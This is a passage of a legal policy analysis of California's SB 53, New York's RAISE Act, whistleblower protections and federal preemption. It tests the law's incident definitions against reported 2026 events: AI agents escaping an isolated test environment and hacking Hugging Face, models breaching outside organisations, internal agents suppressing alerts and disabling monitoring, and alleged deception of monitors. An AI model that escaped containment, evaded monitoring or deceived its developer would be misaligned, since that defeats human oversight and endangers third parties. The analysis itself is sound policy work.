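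Officials could also forward reports selectively, sending the most alarming ones if the governor's administration wants stronger rules and none if it opposes them. The section does not specify how legislators must handle a confidential report, which gives a cautious official another reason to withhold it.

### Testing the definition on the incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 show how important the definition is. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment meant to be isolated from the internet, then hacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and allegedly involved some 700 agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

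The definition covers only frontier models. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), OpenAI has described the models as a combination that included GPT-5.6 and an "even more capable pre-release model". Both probably exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, though an outsider would need OpenAI's compute figures to confirm this. A model can be a frontier model before its developer deploys it, so it doesn't matter that one of them was unreleased.

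The clauses on model weights and loss of control are easy to rule out on the known facts, because both require death or bodily injury. The Associated Press mentions no death or injury from the attack, and neither does the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). (SB 53's separate chapter on whistleblowers is a little wider, since there the theft of weights also counts if it damages property.)

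The clause on "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" is harder to apply. The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk well, since the definition includes a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. On a strict reading, such a risk materializes only when harm of that size occurs, and nobody has reported harm close to that size here.

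The state could argue that a smaller harm is enough if the model's conduct also created a foreseeable risk of a much larger one. The clause refers only to "harm", without repeating the figures, and SB 53 directs courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The state would still have to show that the attack could foreseeably have contributed to $1 billion in damage, perhaps by pointing to how many other organisations rely on Hugging Face. The strict reading fits the words better, because the risk that has to materialise is by definition a risk of enormous harm.

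The remaining clause, on deception, can apply even if no one was hurt. The state would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls, that they did so outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

Escaping from a test environment subverts a control, but it need not involve deception. According to the Associated Press, the agents used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face. That is closer to deception, but the clause covers only deception of the developer. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". This would help to show that the developer was deceived, though the allegation is about the company's models in general.

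OpenAI could answer that the attack happened during a test. This defence works only if the test was designed to elicit deception of OpenAI to subvert its controls. A test of how well a model can hack would not qualify. As for increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", the Los Angeles Times reports. Those statements would make it awkward for the company to argue that the attack demonstrated no increase in risk. The Hugging Face attack is arguably a critical safety incident under the deception clause, but this is far from certain.

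Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. The scale of harm raises the same difficulty as in the Hugging Face case, and the deception clause may fit less well. If a test mistakenly leaves real systems within reach, a model can attack them without deceiving its developer. The clause would cover the breaches only if the models also hid their actions from Anthropic's monitoring.

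IBTimes UK reports that, according to California's lawsuit, OpenAI's models also accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that the lawsuit describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. A loss of privacy is not a bodily injury, even though most people would call such access a serious incident.

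The state might argue that the data is property, since SB 53 includes intangible property in its definition. For a database covering 25 million people, losses of just over $40 a person would exceed the $1 billion threshold. But copying a record leaves the original in place, so a court might well decide that nobody had lost or damaged any property.

Of the year's events, the closest fit may be the discovery that OpenAI's internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The monitoring was the developer's own, and the exception for evaluations may not apply because the agents were deployed internally. However, "were able to" might mean only that the agents had this ability, not that they used it outside a test. Also, an agent that openly switches off a monitor has not necessarily deceived anyone, though suppressing an alert so that nobody notices comes much closer to deception.

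| Incident | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Deception of the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Only on the lenient reading | Arguable |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | Only on the lenient reading | Weak, unless the models also hid their actions from Anthropic |
| OpenAI's models access government data | Weak, since the harm is mainly to privacy | Depends on whether the models hid their actions from OpenAI |
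| OpenAI's internal agents can disable monitoring | No harm reported | Strongest of the four |

Proposals made in California in 2026 would widen the definition and cut the deadline to 48 hours.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of these incidents led to a report under section 22757.13. Reports are exempt from public-records requests, and SB 53 does not require the developer or the Office of Emergency Services to announce them. The lack of an announcement is therefore not evidence that the companies failed to file. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. But this does not satisfy the duty to report, because developers must send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The first yearly summary may give a total, but an anonymised total would not show which of these incidents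 it included.

### The Attorney General's suit against OpenAI

Bonta has taken a different legal route. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of that month, and sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties the state may name later.

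Bonta's complaint is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). In it, he alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company promised strict controls and constant oversight during testing while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations. Pusateri replied that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI for a problem "identified by every major AI lab" and that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office.

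IBTimes UK lists two claims, neither of them under SB 53. The first is for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The second is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state can use this law to sue over a practice that another statute forbids, so Bonta could rely on a breach of SB 53 without making it a separate claim. However, the Los Angeles Times describes the second claim as one about "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices and does not mention SB 53.

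Bonta's earlier statements did not emphasise SB 53 either. When he announced the subpoena, he promised to enforce two new California laws on children's chatbots and chatbot-enabled toys once they took effect, but he did not name SB 53, which had been in force for nine months (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, lists the areas of state law he was watching as consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights.

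Bonta's office had reason to know that SB 53 might apply to OpenAI. In February 2026, a watchdog had claimed that OpenAI violated the law in connection with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

Some of the allegations would fit other parts of SB 53. A promise of constant oversight could be a materially misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI's researchers did not apply controls promised in its safety framework, the state could seek a penalty without having to show that anything met the definition of a critical safety incident.

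The size of the penalties does not explain the state's choice of law. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, while a single violation of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. A court could count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation, which might produce a much larger sum.

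The remedies available under other laws better explain why Bonta used those laws first. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties, so a case based on that section alone might end with a fine and leave the testing environment unchanged. SB 53 also preserves remedies under other laws, so Bonta gave up nothing by starting with them. He may also have had tactical reasons, such as avoiding an argument over whether the attack involved a "catastrophic risk."

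The dispute over the subpoena shows how little the state can learn without a company's cooperation. According to The Vanguard USA, which cites the news site CyberScoop, Bonta complains that he received "just a smattering of publicly available information", a few dozen redacted messages and some self-serving blog posts. Pusateri describes constructive cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with Bonta's complaint, and no court has decided between the two accounts. If a subpoena produced so little, the short statement SB 53 requires in an incident report would be unlikely to produce more.

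The lawsuit made public the figure of more than 80 losses of control about six weeks before the first yearly summary was due. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI itself reported these cases and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If none of them injured anyone, caused catastrophic harm or met the conditions of the deception clause, the Office of Emergency Services could accurately tell legislators that OpenAI's testing had produced no critical safety incidents in 2026.

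## Whistleblower channels and the Attorney General's yearly report

Developers write their own incident reports, so the state has reason to want a second source inside the company. SB 53 protects some employees who report concerns to the Attorney General, who must summarise their disclosures for the legislature and the governor every year from 1 January 2027. These employees can warn of a danger before anyone is hurt, while developers are seldom required to. But the summary covers only some of the disclosures staff may make, and the best-known staff warning of 2026 appeared on social media instead.

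### Who may disclose what, and to whom

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) gives their text, which defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That plainly includes someone who tests whether a model can help make weapons and excludes a recruiter, but many jobs fall in between. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would include only the team that handles catastrophic risk. The courts may have to decide which reading applies.

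Until they do, developers make the first decision. Developers must notify covered employees of their rights by posting a notice at work or by sending each of them a yearly notice that the employee acknowledges. An engineer who never gets a notice might reasonably conclude that she has no protection.

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses one of two things:

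- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53's rules for frontier developers, such as the duty to report incidents or to follow its own safety framework.

A covered employee may report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct it. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. California's is the better reading, because "federal authority" already covers the federal Attorney General. It is less clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, a doubt LawAI shares.

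The list includes neither the Office of Emergency Services nor California's legislature, even though SB 53's reports are meant to inform the legislature. An employee can still report a violation of SB 53 to the Office under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which protects disclosures of illegal conduct to any government agency. A covered employee who wants to warn of a danger that breaks no law has to report it to someone on the list instead.

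These sections bind every frontier developer, including those with too little revenue to face SB 53's civil penalties. Developers may not retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected disclosure, or use a contract or policy to prevent one. Contractors have no such protection, though LawAI notes that companies often rely on them to test models for safety. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. Proposals made in 2026 would protect contractors and former employees.

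### What the wider definitions add

The Labor Code sections define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, with no compute threshold. A frontier developer might distil a small model, using well under 10^26 operations, that can give expert help in making a nerve agent. The developer's safety framework would not have to cover that model, and SB 53 would only encourage the developer to report incidents involving it. A covered employee could still disclose the danger. The employer must be a frontier developer, however, so staff at a company whose largest model took 10^25 operations cannot rely on these sections.

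The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident is also wider. It includes a theft of model weights that causes only property damage, whereas a developer has to report a theft only if it leads to death or bodily injury. But the Labor Code sections use the term only to define who is a covered employee, so the wider definition strengthens the case for covering security staff without adding to what they may disclose. A security engineer who learned of a theft that caused only property damage would still need to show that it created a catastrophic danger or that the company had broken one of SB 53's rules, perhaps by neglecting the security measures in its safety framework.

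The threshold for disclosing a danger is high. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths does not meet it, nor does a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. It adds that New York's general law covers significant harm to even one person. A catastrophic risk can consist entirely of property damage above $1 billion, but an employee's disclosure must concern a danger to "public health or safety", so a warning that a model might destroy a bank's records without hurting anyone may not qualify.

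Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only above this catastrophic threshold. The threshold applies to disclosures of dangers, but not to disclosures of violations, which require no minimum harm. The paper imagines an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face. To disclose this to California's Attorney General as a danger, she would have needed reason to believe that it could cause harm on that scale. She could instead have disclosed it as a violation if she had good reason to think that OpenAI was breaking a promise in its safety framework, such as a promise to isolate its tests.

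A precise framework therefore gives employees more to report. This is one more reason for a cautious lawyer to prefer a vague one.

### The internal process and the courts

Large frontier developers must also offer covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for disclosing dangers and violations anonymously. The developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

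This process could get a serious concern to a company's board within three months. But LawAI identifies several weaknesses. SB 53 does not define a reasonable process, so a company could put its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, in charge. Companies can probably identify who made many of the disclosures, and the statute does not expressly forbid them to try. An employee may use the process if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but to sue over retaliation she needs reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with an honest but weakly supported concern could therefore use the process correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her employer identified and fired her.

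In court, an employee only has to show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the developer's decision to punish her. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief, such as stopping a dismissal, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law. The judge must also consider whether the case would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins may recover her legal fees.

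According to National Law Review, an employee can sue over retaliation herself, while only the Attorney General can enforce the rest of SB 53. Her lawsuit is probably the main deterrent, because the state's fine for retaliation is negligible for a company with over $500 million in revenue. LawAI puts that fine at no more than $10,000 per violation.

These rules help only people whose disclosures qualify. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. A concern about child safety is unlikely to involve a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, so she would have needed to rely on a violation of SB 53 or some other law.

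### From a disclosure to the yearly report

In the earlier example, a developer discovers on 3 March 2027 that a model has falsified its activity logs. This time, the developer decides that the event is not a critical safety incident and files nothing, but a covered employee disagrees. Once the 18 March deadline passes, she has reason to believe that her employer has violated SB 53, and she tells the Attorney General. If she believes that the model poses a catastrophic danger to the public, she does not have to wait for the deadline.

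An employee can contact the Attorney General's office directly or call the whistleblower hotline that it runs. LawAI says that the Attorney General refers hotline calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every incident report from a developer, but it does not require the Attorney General to review employees' disclosures. The Attorney General's yearly report covers only disclosures that the Attorney General has reviewed, so it might leave out a call that the office passed to another agency without reviewing it.

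If they do review it, the disclosure should appear in the report due at the start of 2028. Section 22757.14(d) places the same limits on that report as on the yearly incident summary, and also says it must not compromise the confidentiality of a covered employee.

The confidentiality exclusion may remove more from the report than any other, because a whistleblower's employer is the reader most able to identify her. A sentence about falsified logs would tell the public very little, but the developer would know which model had falsified them and perhaps which five people knew about it. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. Even if there are several more by 2028, the Attorney General may have to omit the subject of a disclosure and publish only the number of disclosures.

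Many disclosures would not be in that number at all.

| Disclosure | Protection in California | In the Attorney General's yearly report? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered employee tells the Attorney General of a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | Section 1107.1 | Yes, once he has reviewed it |
| Covered employee uses the company's anonymous process | Section 1107.1, if she has reasonable cause | No |
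| Covered employee tells a federal authority | Section 1107.1 | No |
| Another employee tells the Attorney General of a violation of SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | Not required |
| Another employee tells the Attorney General of a danger that breaks no law | None in either section | Not required |
| Contractor tells the Attorney General of a danger or violation | None in either section | Not required |
| Employee warns the public | No explicit protection in SB 53 | No |

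The Attorney General could voluntarily add figures for disclosures from other employees and from contractors. He cannot count internal disclosures, because companies do not have to send them to him. A low total might mean that staff saw few problems, trusted the internal process, or were afraid to use either channel.

Legislators could learn much more from a disclosure itself. The Attorney General can forward covered employees' reports to the legislature, as with individual incident reports, but must first consider the same risks. Those risks do not include the employee's confidentiality, which the yearly report must protect, so this route gives legislators the most detail but protects the source least. Covered employees' disclosures are at least exempt from the California Public Records Act, so the employer could not use that Act to obtain a copy.

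Experience in finance suggests that a whistleblower channel needs rules that officials can change. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. The Securities and Exchange Commission then wrote rules under Dodd-Frank against the methods companies used to buy employees' silence. California's Attorney General cannot write such rules under SB 53. If AI companies found a lawful new way to discourage disclosures, he could describe it in his report, but the legislature would have to prohibit it.

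### New York's general law

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. According to the text from the New York State Senate, section 1424 leaves rights under existing law unchanged, so AI staff in New York depend on the state's general whistleblower law.

According to LawAI, that law is broader than California's general law because it covers contractors and protects people who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. An outside tester who warned the state that a model could kill ten people might therefore have protection in New York but none under SB 53. California's Labor Code applies only to employees whose contracts are governed by California law, so two people doing the same job for one developer could have different rights.

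New York law does not require anyone to tell legislators about these disclosures. The DFS office's yearly report must cover critical safety incidents but need not mention whistleblowers. The office may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could describe staff warnings it hears about. Employees can also report an incident to the office as members of the public, though the office can choose not to review what they send.

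### Public warnings in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said in the second week of September 2026 that he had resigned. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that one reason he gave was that AI's own developers sincerely fear it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He posted his warning in a public thread on X, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

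By 15 September, Reuters was reporting Senate talks on a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. The same day, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face attack did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action.

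Coxon's influence is hard to separate from that of other events. The heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development within days of his resignation, and members of Congress had also been responding to the Hugging Face attack for weeks. WLRN lists a bill of 23 July that would require AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and another, announced on 9 September, whose sponsors cited the attack.

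The alarm did not quickly produce a law either. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block, to advance a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Senator Rand Paul objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks as an alternative to a binding rule. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could cause further delay (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

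Even so, SB 53's channel could hardly have drawn the same attention. If Coxon had been a covered employee and had told California's Attorney General exactly what he told the public, his statement might not have qualified, because a widespread belief about the coming years is not obviously a "specific" danger. If it had qualified, legislators would have learned of it about four months later as part of a total, without his name, his employer or his words, details that give a public resignation much of its force.

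LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage, and that the law offered him little protection. That June, he and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. SB 53 partly addresses that complaint, but it protects only covered employees who disclose catastrophic dangers through its approved channels.

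The channel is better suited to details that an employee could not safely publish. Someone who knows that a company has disabled a promised safeguard can tell the Attorney General when that happened and who decided it. Bonta would presumably value such information, since he complained that his subpoena to OpenAI had produced very little. If it led to a lawsuit, the court filings could make public what his yearly report has to leave out, as his November complaint did with OpenAI's losses of control. But LawAI warns that he has no clear mandate to step in when a disclosure reveals a danger but no violation.

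California's legislators could also ask employees to testify. LawAI notes that section 1102.5 protects employees who give information to a public body holding a hearing or inquiry. That protection covers disclosures about violations of law. An employee who told a legislative committee about a lawful but dangerous practice would have no clear protection under either law.

### Federal whistleblower bills

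The main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would avoid several of these limits. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and its sponsors include Hawley and the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Sayidali and colleagues say that it would protect AI employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety. The danger would not have to reach the scale of catastrophe that SB 53 requires.

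The bill also covers former employees, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) from the Office of Senator Chris Coons. Accounts differ on contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists them as covered, while Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added them. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and go to federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and damages, according to Whistleblower Network News' *AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector*.

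The bill has spent more than a year in the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he cannot schedule a HELP vote on it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter in which 22 organisations urged the HELP chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent. Legal 500 still listed it as pending on 5 November.

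In June 2026, Grassley and Coons had also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. A vote to begin debate on the Senate's version failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, for reasons unrelated to AI. The Senate had still not taken up the bill in early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.

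The midterm elections may have improved the chances of a federal law. Wiblin sees signs, though not clear ones, that large majorities in both parties support protecting AI whistleblowers. A bill may need that much support because President Trump, who has opposed new rules for AI, could veto it, and an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) gives the Democrats 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 259 in the House. If every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Trump might not veto a bill confined to whistleblowers.

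Grassley's bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, the same week California's first report on covered employees is due. He would then have to reintroduce it.

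## Federal substitutes for state reporting and the bar on local rules

California's yearly incident summary depends on developers reporting incidents to the state. SB 53 lets the state accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, and a developer that follows the federal standard may then not have to send California any incident reports. The statute also voids city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have been trying for a year to override state AI laws altogether.

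### How a federal standard can replace a state report

Subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13, which AGORA reproduces, set out the procedure:

1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document must set a standard for reporting critical safety incidents that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
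2. A frontier developer declares to the office that it intends to follow the federal document instead of section 22757.13.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with that section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it violates SB 53.
4. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation. The office must revoke it if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

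The office does not have to designate anything, but it may designate federal guidance documents as well as binding rules. Federal guidance is normally not binding, but if a developer declares that it will follow designated guidance, California can enforce that guidance against the developer.

However, SB 53's penalty section may not cover every breach of a federal standard. It covers a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident as section 22757.13 requires, which should include failing to file the federal report, but it does not list other breaches. If the standard also required developers to preserve their logs after an incident, a developer that deleted them would violate SB 53 but might face no penalty.

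The duty to revoke has no deadline either, and SB 53 does not require the office to check whether the federal document has changed. If a federal agency weakened its guidance in March and the office revoked the designation in September, developers could argue that following the weaker version satisfied California law during those six months.

Large frontier developers would still have to send the office quarterly summaries of risk from internal use after switching to a federal standard, because those summaries fall under a different section, 22757.12.

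### What California would stop seeing

If the developer in the earlier example, which discovers falsified activity logs on 3 March 2027, has chosen a federal standard with a 72-hour deadline, it must tell a federal agency by 6 March, 12 days before California's deadline. But under SB 53 the federal standard need not require a report to California, so the Office of Emergency Services may not receive one.

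The yearly summary would then probably omit this incident, and the office would have no report to forward to legislators. A better federal standard could therefore leave California's legislature less informed.

Federal substitutes could also make California's summary misleading. If five developers each had two incidents a year and three of them switched to the federal standard, the total in the summary would fall from ten to four, even though AI had become no safer. To compare one year with the next, readers would need to know how many developers had switched. SB 53 does not require the office to publish that number, though the office could do so voluntarily.

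Because designation is optional, the office could withhold it until the federal agency agreed to share its reports. It is less clear whether the office could instead designate the standard and order developers to send copies, since subdivision (h) authorises regulations "designating" federal documents and does not mention further conditions.

New York's RAISE Act has almost the same procedure but closes this gap. Section 1422(9), in the New York State Senate text, requires a developer that uses a federal standard to send the DFS office copies of its incident reports "concurrently with sending them to federal authorities". The duty covers every critical safety incident report that the federal standard requires. If the federal definition of an incident were wider than New York's, the DFS office would receive more reports than under New York's own rule.

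California might get its missing reports from New York's DFS office, which may pass incident reports to "other governmental entities". The California summary is not limited to incidents that developers report to California directly. But the DFS office has no duty to share its reports, so California would be relying on a New York regulator for information about companies based in San Francisco.

### No federal standard clearly qualifies yet

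Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, was still calling for mandatory AI incident reporting in November 2026, which suggests that no general federal duty to report incidents existed then. The remaining possible federal substitutes for state reporting are regulations, guidance and other documents from the executive branch.

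An executive order mainly instructs federal agencies. Trump's June 2026 order could provide a substitute for state reporting only if it, or an agency document issued under it, specified which incidents developers must report and how soon.

The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September is also a weak candidate, mainly because of its subject. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which is a standard for reporting incidents to a government. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) describes the accord as a series of voluntary steps that largely let the companies police themselves, but being voluntary would not disqualify it, since guidance is voluntary too.

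The federal government could still issue guidance. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, the Department of Justice set up a Super Intelligence Task Force after an executive order of 29 September, and one of its co-chairs said the department planned to strengthen routine reporting on the technology's risks. Any resulting document would qualify in California only if it matched SB 53's reporting standard in substance.

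The closest match is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It uses the 10^26 threshold and includes incident reporting. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) follows parts of SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident nearly word for word. However, the bill would also restrict what states may require, so it might displace the state duty instead of serving as a substitute for it.

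### A year of attempts to override state laws

Preemption means that a higher government's law displaces a lower government's. Under section 5(e), SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Section 5(d) adds a narrower exception where the act "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, if a military contract forbade a company to tell outsiders about an incident, the company could argue that it no longer had to tell California.

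Congress had rejected a broad override before either state acted. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme.

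The order did not void any state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to void state laws. EPIC made the same objection in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat a law such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

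The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's law, but no court ruled on its validity before Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the administration's theories would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute. The Justice Department has since folded the original task force into its Super Intelligence Task Force, which, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), will coordinate the department's civil suits in this field.

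Political pressure may have achieved more than the legal claims. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, with the same 10^26 threshold, public safety plans, and incident reports within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the administration helped stop it. Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator with 69.5 per cent of the primary vote, and he plans to reintroduce the proposal. In Connecticut, the governor signed a broad AI law even though a trade group had asked for a veto.

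Congress returned to the subject in June 2026 with a draft from Obernolte and Trahan that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Less than two weeks later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose a three-year freeze in a House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. They warned that technology companies would use it to get state laws struck down in court.

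The FRONTIER Act is narrower. Section 9(b) of the July version would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting, outside audits and transparency about risk, according to Broadband Breakfast. Incident reporting and transparency are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In return, the federal government would gain powers that neither state has. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes emergency orders restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Congress would receive each order and a report every six months on how the power is used.

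The federal bill's effect on the state reviews depends largely on what "new" means. If it refers to obligations that a state creates after the bill becomes law, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would remain in force as they stood, but California could not add audits or a shorter reporting deadline, even if its yearly reports strongly supported the change. If it refers to anything beyond the federal duties, parts of the existing laws could also be preempted.

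Trahan has since proposed the opposite approach in an outline of 19 November. It calls for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the bill and override weaker ones. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that she may advance the new version without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Under a floor, the state reviews would still be useful because legislators could act on them. But a floor would also invite lawsuits over which law is stronger. If a state law protected whistleblowers better than the federal one but required weaker audits, a court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

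Trahan has not released the full text of the new version. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the original has been in two House committees since the day it was introduced. Like Grassley's whistleblower bill, it will lapse if it does not pass by early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

### What California's cities may still do

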